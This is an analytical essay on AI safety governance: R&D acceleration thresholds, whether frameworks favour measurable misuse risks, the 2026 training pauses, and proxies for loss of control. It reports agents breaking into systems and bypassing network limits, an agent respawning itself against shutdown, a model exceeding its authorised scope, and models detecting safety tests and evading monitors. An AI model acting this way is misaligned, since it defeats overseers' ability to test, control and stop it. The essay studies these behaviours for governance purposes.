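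Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not the productivity of its researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's benchmark scores were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely offset a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

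Even with a numerical threshold, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it. The company's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

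METR's broader estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is treated loosely as a probability distribution, there is a little over a one-in-three chance that the true rate was above two. This is more useful than arguing about "meaningful" help, because the two sides disagreed about a measurement and could name the data that would settle it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. The filing, which Zinner quotes, bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than current models. Waiting for proof would have been a mistake, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR checked the measurements, and Anthropic had redacted some of its forecasts from what METR could publish.

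In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi predicted that a leading company would change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic's July revision looks a little like that, but its November decision doesn't, because the company declared the threshold met before it had to.

The number measures the speed of progress, which can be fast whether or not a model is dangerous. A perfectly obedient model could double the rate of progress, and a misaligned one could sabotage its successors without speeding anything up. Even so, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to make a public case about misalignment once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this ability out had become more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on sabotage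 risk without deciding that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic has also changed its response to crossing a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its recommendations for the whole industry from what it plans to do alone, which includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, alignment assessments and stronger attack testing. It commits to delaying development only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It can still choose to wait, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it later put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard.

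The threshold can trigger an external review, which should be easy for an outsider to check. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, at least one external reviewer must see the full text and publish an assessment. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. The November determination concerned future models, and the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have met its threshold without yet having a model that triggers the review.

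## Whether measurability has tilted governance toward misuse

Companies' safety frameworks set more complete thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks than for misalignment. This may be because drafters regulate what they can measure, in which case the imbalance would reflect the state of testing rather than the size of the dangers. The testable claim is that risks that are easier to measure receive more binding rules than their expected harm warrants.

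The claim that measurability has tilted governance toward misuse means that drafters wrote more rules about misuse because it can be tested for, and that the danger doesn't justify the extra rules. The first part is wrong if drafters would have written the same rules without any tests, and the second is wrong if misuse really is the larger danger.

### Comparing rules with expected harm

Nobody can judge whether the attention to misuse is proportionate without an estimate of the expected harm from misalignment, and that estimate is missing. A partial substitute is to calculate how likely extinction would have to be to match the expected deaths from misuse. Righetti's model implies that AI able to help science graduates make influenza would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody added safeguards. In a population of 8 billion, a 1.5-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction has the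 same expected toll, which adds up to roughly a one-in-9,000 chance by 2100.

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, more than 30 times the break-even figure. Someone who accepts that median should worry more about extinction than about lone attackers starting epidemics, even without counting future generations, but someone who agrees with the superforecasters' lower quartile, which was close to zero, may not. The extinction forecasts also include misuse, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the two risks.

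Expected harm is an incomplete guide because a rule is only worth having if it reduces the harm. The superforecasters' median works out at about 400,000 expected deaths a year. A rule that removed 1% of that risk would save 4,000 lives a year in expectation, while a rule that halved Righetti's risk would save 6,000. If measurable risks are also the ones that rules can reduce, some tilt toward them is sensible. That would justify putting more rules on misuse, but not neglecting research into how to measure misalignment.

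### Measurability as an entry requirement

The most direct evidence that measurability has tilted governance toward misuse is in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible without frontier AI), and instantaneous or irremediable. "Measurable" means that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Tracked categories have the capability thresholds that can delay a release. OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes these categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

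OpenAI rearranged its categories when it introduced these criteria. It had tracked "model autonomy" as one category, but now tracks only the part concerning AI self-improvement. It moved two other parts to a list of research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The other is a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. The research list also includes sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use, and undermining safeguards. The research categories have no thresholds, so there are none for much of what people fear about loss of control.

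Being on that list still has some consequences. If a model is capable of long-range autonomy and also reaches a high level in a tracked category, OpenAI may have to report on its safeguards against misalignment. For self-replication, though, the only response OpenAI lists is to make it a tracked category.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the same five criteria to Meta, but Meta lists only four, and "measurable" isn't one of them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) came close to requiring measurability, since Meta counted a risk as plausible only if it could define "simulatable threat scenarios" for it. That version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control, but only for two failures whose pathways are "identifiable and measurable": losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing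 the ability to monitor it in operation. Other threat models have to wait for more research. Measurability therefore no longer determines whether Meta's framework covers loss of control at all, but it does determine how much of it the framework covers.

Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses, excluded autonomy and self-replication. Stelling and colleagues quote its reason: studies of the likelihood of such capabilities and harms "are limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That is a fair reason not to set a precise threshold, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. A company that excludes risks for this reason will ignore any danger that researchers have neglected.

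Cohere rejected radiological and nuclear risks on the same grounds, even though they are forms of misuse. This suggests a test. Some misuse is hard to measure and some routes to loss of control are comparatively easy, so one can see which property better predicts a risk's treatment. OpenAI's choices look like this:

| Risk | Type | State of measurement, according to OpenAI | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
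| Biological and chemical weapons | Misuse | Mature tests | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly misuse | Mature tests | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Misuse | Impossible to study fully outside classified settings | Research list |
| AI self-improvement | Could weaken human control | Has its own tests | Tracked |
| Long-range autonomy and self-replication | Loss of control | Immature threat models | Research list |

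These risks divide more clearly by measurability than by whether they involve misuse or misalignment. The nuclear row is the strongest evidence, because nuclear risk is a misuse risk and OpenAI still moved it down to the research list. But OpenAI also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, so it may have moved nuclear risk down partly because the risk seemed unlikely. The sample is also small, with only five rows from one company.

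Meta's 2025 framework complicates the claim that measurability tilted governance toward misuse. Meta conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give definitive quantitative measures of uplift, but it kept weapons in the framework and left the assessment to experts and senior managers. Weapons would also have failed a strict standard of measurement, so either Meta's standard was loose or something besides measurability led Meta to include weapons.

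Companies may also choose their risks first and write the criteria afterwards. OpenAI published its criteria and its new categories together, so outsiders can't tell which came first. But OpenAI said that Meta's list of criteria partly informed its own, and "measurable" is the only criterion without a counterpart on Meta's list, so OpenAI presumably added it deliberately.

These policies are all voluntary, but the claim concerns binding rules, where it holds up less well. California, New York and Illinois all include a model's evasion of control in their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the EU's code applies the same procedure to loss of control as to weapons. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with these laws has tiers for loss of control, although OpenAI calls them "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. It also calls its approach to harmful manipulation, which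 is largely a misuse risk, exploratory. Legislators can evidently make a company address a risk that it would otherwise leave on a research list. The resulting commitments are looser, however, since a company can substantially revise an exploratory tier without anyone being able to say that it lowered a standard.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Legislators face the same choice as the companies when they decide how much evidence of a risk to require before regulating it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads to systematic neglect of some risks, because the available evidence is biased.

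Part of the bias comes from what is easy to study. Developers can easily spot and train away a language model's openly hostile statements about a group, for instance, while subtler prejudice in its associations persists. Lack of precedent also contributes. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Companies also withhold evidence. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, and they compare calls for more proof to the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s.

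One of Casper and colleagues' targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In the passage they quote, Bommasani and his co-authors ask for "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". That condition matters because a ban or a licensing scheme imposes burdens from the day it starts and may be aimed at the wrong thing. If fear alone could justify one, a legislature would have no way to choose among the many disasters people can imagine. By studying marginal risk, officials can at least learn where a rule about AI might help.

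Casper and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen possible process rules, including registering models, letting outsiders assess risks, documenting how to shut a system down and reporting incidents. Legislators can adopt any of these without first deciding whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger, which makes the list attractive to anyone worried that governance has tilted toward misuse.

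Bommasani and co-authors also called for a registry, evaluations, red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) and incident reports, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues complain that the article gave regulators no specific role in this work and that its milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been reached. They also point out that five of the article's seventeen authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. These affiliations are a good reason to read the argument sceptically, but they don't refute it.

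Demands for evidence have not always favoured rules against misuse. In 2024 they helped to defeat California's SB 1047, which was largely about misuse. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, and Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for his veto. A strict standard of evidence favours action on harms that already happen every day, such as fraud, over action on terrorist attacks or misaligned systems. A standard shifts attention from misalignment to misuse only if it accepts an uplift trial or an expert's threat model but excludes arguments about loss of control. Some companies seem to have settled on roughly that standard, but Casper and colleagues don't show that governments have.

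### What the government institutes test

Britain and the United States both renamed their AI Safety Institutes in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February, when the government emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks to national security and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

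The American centre's remit uses the word "demonstrable", which is close to "measurable" in OpenAI's criteria. The remit therefore fits the claim that measurability has tilted governance toward misuse. But the centre's national-security mission would explain the remit equally well, because it would lead the centre to study weapons and hacking even without good tests for them.

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a security remit can include loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts models' success on autonomy tasks alongside their performance in chemistry, biology and cyber security. The autonomy tasks include simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, even though OpenAI considered the threat model for self-replication too immature for a tracked category. Success on these tasks doesn't measure the probability of a takeover, just as success on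 a biology test doesn't measure the probability of an epidemic.

A testing institute's remit is weak evidence about binding rules, because the institute produces information that someone else has to turn into an obligation. But if officials act only on what the institute reports, a narrow remit today could produce narrow rules in a few years.

### Rival explanations

Weapons and cyber security had experts long before chatbots became a concern. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), companies adapted threat modelling, the practice of working out how an attacker could cause harm, from cyber security and national security. Drafters of rules on misuse could therefore start from a method designed for human adversaries, but they had much less to borrow for rules on misaligned models.

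Expertise is hard to separate from measurability as an explanation, because it is often what makes a risk measurable. Virologists can design an uplift trial because they know which laboratory steps are difficult. Nuclear weapons separate the two a little. Governments have had specialists in them for eighty years, but the knowledge is classified and OpenAI can't build its own tests from it. OpenAI put nuclear risks on the research list, so expertise doesn't seem to have been enough when the company couldn't turn it into a test.

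National-security agencies may also have pulled policy toward misuse. Terrorism and hacking already have ministries, budgets and legislative committees, and officials who work on them will ask for rules about AI. Misaligned systems had no comparable group of officials working on them. This explains the American centre's remit better than the statutes, since California's law and the EU's code both include loss of control. And if the security lobby were strong enough to shape company policies, nuclear weapons should have stayed near the top of OpenAI's policy.

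Drafters may instead have sincerely believed that misuse was more likely or would come sooner. In 2025, Meta called cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons "the most urgent catastrophic outcomes" and contrasted them with a wide range of theoretical risks. If Meta was right, its framework's emphasis on misuse needed no correction. Meta later added loss of control, which could mean that its beliefs had changed or that it had found something it could measure. Measurement can also shape beliefs, because a danger supported by trial results and a rising trend is easier to take seriously than one that rests on a chain of argument.

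Judging by the companies' own statements, measurability probably had some effect on their policies. The statements give little indication of how large that effect was compared with those of the other three factors.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies made some of their largest sacrifices over their own agents' conduct. If they acted only on risks they could measure, the largest should have been over misuse. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

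In September, OpenAI suspended other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised in internal tests.

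These decisions are evidence against a simple version of the causal claim, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because each followed an observed incident. An argument that agents might one day escape a test is hard to score, whereas a break-in at a named company has a date, a victim and computer logs, and investigators can count the agents that took part. The incidents may have prompted the pauses by making one part of misalignment measurable.

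The timing is consistent with that. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no threshold for agents that break out of a test, and the company tightened its controls after agents had broken out of one. But a public break-in also brings press coverage, angry victims and legal exposure. A company might stop training for those reasons even if it learned nothing about the probability of a worse event.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case because a result from internal tests reportedly triggered the decision. OpenAI could measure how often the model exceeded its authority and apparently acted on what it found. But the decision followed a summer of incidents, which may have changed how seriously managers took the result, so the case is less informative than a similar one from an earlier, quieter year would have been.

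It is also hard to say how much of this concerned misalignment alone. When OpenAI tightened its controls in August, it cited Astra's possible cyber capabilities as well as the Hugging Face break-in. A model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous whether a criminal uses it or it acts on its own.

The pauses were also voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when it is confident enough to resume, and no published threshold required it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can respond strongly to misalignment while its written policy remains tilted toward misuse, so the next company in the same position could continue without breaking its own policy.

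### Whether extinction crowds out measurable harm

Some people have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from mass harms that officials could measure and prevent now. For example, a legislative committee that devotes its only hearing of the year to superintelligence would have no hearing left to examine how DNA orders are screened.

Evidence on public attention gives this worry little support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. They also report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the widely publicised statement of 2023, though about 60% of people tell pollsters that they are concerned about losing control of AI. Since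 people seldom search for it, AI extinction probably takes up little of the public's attention.

The study is limited evidence on this point because Trippenbach and colleagues set out to learn which messages would build support for regulation, not whether one message displaces another. Displacement could also happen among officials rather than voters. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy.

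The clearest evidence from lawmakers suggests the opposite. The California, New York and Illinois statutes define catastrophic risk without mentioning extinction. If the warnings of 2023 influenced these laws, they helped produce rules about much smaller disasters.

### Data that would decide the question

Someone could extend the comparison of OpenAI's categories to all twelve companies with published frameworks, recording whether each one has a threshold that can stop a release for nuclear weapons, biological weapons, self-replication and AI self-improvement. Companies would likely treat nuclear weapons much as they treat self-replication if measurability drives the choice, and more like biological weapons if national security concerns matter more. Independent experts would have to rate how measurable each risk is without seeing the frameworks, since a company may call a risk hard to measure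 to excuse not setting a threshold.

The timing of new thresholds would also help distinguish measurability from sincere belief as the cause, since frameworks go through many versions and researchers publish new tests on known dates. If thresholds tend to appear soon after a usable test, while experts' estimates of the risk stay the same, measurability is probably the cause. If they follow changes in those estimates instead, sincere belief is the better explanation. xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty may exist because a test was available, but one case can't settle the question. The incidents of 2026 make later versions harder to interpret, because they changed the available measurements, people's beliefs and the political pressure at once.

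Companies' internal records would be more direct evidence. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models for the company's tracked categories. The group's documents from early 2025 might show whether staff rated self-replication as severe and likely but left it off the tracked list because they had no test for it. A legislative inquiry or a lawsuit could obtain them.

None of this would show whether the tilt is larger than expected harm warrants. To find out, a single panel of experts would have to estimate the harm from each risk and how much a given rule would reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made such estimates for biological weapons, with and without safeguards and DNA screening. If it did the same for loss of control, officials could compare the two. The estimates would still be opinions that nobody can check, so they could reveal only a very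 lopsided set of rules.

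## Proxies for loss of control

A regulator could measure something that ought to change before people lose control of an AI system, rather than asking experts how likely that loss is. Doctors do this with strokes by measuring blood pressure. Studies that followed thousands of people show how much the risk of stroke rises with it.

A good proxy for loss of control would meet four criteria:

- **It predicts the outcome.** Systems with a higher value are more likely to get out of control.
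- **It allows a threshold.** At some value, a developer or regulator has to act.
- **It gives warning in time.** The value crosses the threshold while people can still respond.
- **It is hard to game.** Neither the developer nor the model can improve the value without reducing the danger.

The first two criteria tend to conflict. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about red lines, thresholds that would trigger a drastic response to AI systems that improve themselves. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the feared event, but nobody can measure that kind of improvement. A limit on the share of a company's code that models write would be easy to check but might have little to do with control.

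### Abilities that a takeover would require

To take over, an AI system would probably have to work for long periods without help and keep running when people tried to shut it down. It might also have to improve itself or build a successor. A low score on tests of these abilities is more informative than a high one, because a model with none of them is unlikely to take over, whatever its aims, but a high score doesn't show that a model would disobey people.

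METR measures the first ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this proxy no longer gives precise values for the most capable models.

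It is also hard to tell from a model's time horizon how dangerous the model is. If a plan needs ten 16-hour tasks in a row and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, the plan succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. A model that checks its work and retries could do much better. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR still listed how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities as something it wanted to understand better.

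Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests models for self-replication against two thresholds. Crossing the yellow line calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the red line calls for suspending development or release. Most models stayed below the yellow line, some reasoning models crossed it, and none crossed the red line.

The next year's edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), describes an agent that noticed an outside process shutting down copies of its service. The agent first added more copies. When the process kept removing them, the agent used a standard administrative command to start a new service from the same files. That is far easier than getting a model's weights out of a guarded company, finding computers that can run them and stopping defenders from switching them off. The test shows that an agent may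 try to keep itself running, but not that it could survive a determined attempt to stop it.

Outsiders have measured the automation of AI research more carefully than any other proxy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one (80% of the extra 0.9, added to 1).

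Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and whether the company has reached it depends on the method used. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, which falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Most of the researchers involved doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had.

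Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons why the figure may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like acceleration.

Outsiders are likely to get this warning late. METR's estimate is higher than an earlier one of 1.7 because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that these models finished training between July and October. A regulator who could test only public models would have seen less acceleration. Outsiders also can't fully repeat METR's analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

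The rate of progress also describes a company rather than a model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR's estimate reflects an internal system, Model 4, whereas the released Claude Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. He thinks the two are close enough that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing the threshold. A drafter could avoid this dispute by applying the threshold to the whole company.

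The threshold also has to apply before AI fully automates research, because a rule that applied only at that point could miss most of the acceleration in research. METR (2026) objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

### One score from 29 tasks

Behavioural tests are meant to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (November 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues combined tests of both into a single score. They adapted a theory from criminology that harmful conduct requires a motive, an ability and weak control. Their version has three factors, divided into 13 aspects that they measure with 29 tasks.

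| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive (*M*) | Curiosity beyond the task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, sycophancy | 10 |
| Harm-enabling capability (*C*) | Autonomy, cyberattacks, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 8 |
| Monitoring evasion (*E*) | Five aspects of noticing oversight and getting past it | 11 |

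Each task gives a result between 0 and 1, where higher means riskier. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor, and multiply:

loss-of-control score = *M* × *C* × *E*

The 13 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Sycophancy and favouring AI were the strongest motives. Hazardous knowledge varied little between models, while autonomy and hacking skill varied a lot. Models were generally good at noticing oversight, averaging 0.71, but were much less inclined to act against it. When Qwen models reasoned step by step before answering, their motive scores rose by 18% to 33%.

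Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by building 400 simulated cases, made up of 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. Each scenario combined one aspect from each factor, such as power-seeking, autonomy and a way of evading the monitor, which was another AI model. A model failed a case if it carried out the dangerous action and the monitor missed it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers also paired each model's failure rate in each scenario with a score based only on the aspects in that scenario. Across those 260 pairs, the correlation was 0.57.

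This is the best evidence so far that simple tests can predict more complicated failures. But the sample is only 13 models, so the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that assumes the models are independent, when five of them are versions of Qwen. A correlation of 0.57 means the score accounts for about a third of the variation between pairs (0.57² ≈ 0.32), so it is a weak guide to how a particular model will behave in a particular situation.

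### What multiplication assumes

Three invented models show how the formula works.

| Invented model | *M* | *C* | *E* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Badly motivated and capable, but easy to monitor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Well motivated, but capable and evasive | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |

Multiplying the factors makes each one necessary, since a zero anywhere gives a score of zero. That seems right for ability, because a model that can't do anything can't do harm. It is riskier for monitoring, because the badly motivated model scores lower than the middling one only on the assumption that the monitor will catch it, and one unmonitored server could make that assumption wrong. If the badly motivated model's evasion rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its score would double to 0.162, close to the highest that Huang and colleagues observed.

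The formula also gives the same score to the badly motivated model and the evasive one, though they need different remedies. Better monitoring matters most for the badly motivated model, while the evasive model is safe only as long as its motives stay good.

Averaging within a factor is harder to defend. A model with a perfect score for hacking and zero for the other two abilities gets 0.33 for capability, the same as a model with 0.33 on all three. But a model that is expert at hacking may not need any knowledge of nuclear physics to escape. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled how the factors interact, for example when a model uses its hacking skill to get past a monitor.

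Some of the tasks are doubtful measures of the aspects they are meant to test. One of the two tests of curiosity counts how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Asking raises the model's risk score, although most people would want a careful assistant to ask. One of the two tests of autonomy is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the set had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

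In one published example of a simulated failure, the agent's instructions include hiding a copy of a dangerous file from the security team. A model that complies has behaved badly, but it may be following orders rather than pursuing its own aim, and a regulator would then see the failure as more like misuse than misalignment.

### From a simulated failure to a takeover

The correlation shows that models with higher scores tend to fail more often, but the score is not a probability of failure, even in the simulations. Qwen3.5-27B failed 32% of the cases, yet no model scored above 0.17. The correlation would be the same if Huang and colleagues doubled every score or divided them all by a million, and it gives no information about how often any of the models would fail outside the laboratory.

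To estimate a real failure rate from the simulated one, an analyst would have to know how often situations like the simulated ones arise in actual use. Suppose a model fails in 30% of them and handles a billion sessions a year. If one session in a million resembles the simulations, the model will fail 300 times a year. If one in a billion does, it will fail about once every three years. The simulations also don't show what share of failures people could not contain, or what share of the uncontained ones would end in a takeover, so the analyst would have to estimate both.

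Without that probability, it is also hard to choose a threshold. Huang and colleagues say current scores are below a level that may enable loss of control, but they have no real case of loss of control from which to estimate that level. A regulator could still use the score to compare models, for instance by requiring an explanation whenever a new model scores well above its predecessor.

A developer could also lower the score by training a model on behaviour like that in the tests. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples aimed at its three worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Adding a monitor given information about the model's particular weaknesses lowered the rate further, to 22%. The researchers kept the training examples separate from the 400 test cases, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. But if companies trained models specifically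 to score well, the correlation of 0.84 might no longer hold, and someone would have to check it again.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It undermines behavioural tests because a model that behaves well only when tested will look safer than it is. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that its newer models can often detect tests.

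Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is being tested. Its investigators use interpretability tools to read a model's internal states during an audit, and an AI judge scores how far this awareness affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

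*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within a few months. The research lab Neo Research tested models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

If a model recognises a share *q* of its tests, then

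measured rate = *q* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose testers see misbehaviour in 5% of cases, and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Rate of misbehaviour when unaware |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 43% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% |

If *q* were 43%, the test would understate the problem by a factor of less than two, which a safety margin could cover. If it were 95%, the same result could come from a model that misbehaves every time it thinks nobody is testing it. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 is not exactly *q*, because it counts only the transcripts in which awareness seemed to affect a choice.

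The table is based on the assumption that models behave better when they are aware of being tested, which may not always be true. A model that takes a scenario for fiction might behave worse than it would in a real situation, and the test would then overstate the danger. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of the direction or size of the effect.

Experiments have found effects of different sizes when models are led to think they are being tested or monitored. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and co-authors, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study by Knecht and co-authors, which found small effects at most on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when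 told they are being watched* that researchers in India told ten mostly older models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. On average, the models followed a rule more often when told they might be monitored, by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

Testers can't solve the problem by discarding the cases in which a model mentions being tested, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic accidentally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 on their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write reasoning that would pass a monitor. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

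This is a particular problem for the loss-of-control score, because both the score and the failures it predicts are measured in tests. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would have a low motive score and a low failure rate. It would therefore fit the correlation but could still be dangerous in use. Its overall score could also fall as it became more aware. Suppose *C* is 0.7 and greater awareness raises *E* from 0.4 to 0.5, but better behaviour under test lowers *M* from 0.4 to 0.2. The score then drops from 0.112 to 0.07.

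More realistic tests would help, since 22 of the 29 tasks are question-and-answer exercises. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a 13 November paper that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Lack of realism affects tests of ability less than tests of behaviour, because a model can fail a programming task on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its ability.

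### The company around the model

A regulator could instead measure the safeguards around a model, which doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applied three methods from older safety-critical industries to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. It treats loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

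They decided against giving each step towards loss of control a probability because there is a lack of past cases, no agreed list of steps, and no mature test of what models tend to do. They looked for weaknesses in how people, software and rules work together, using methods that don't produce probabilities.

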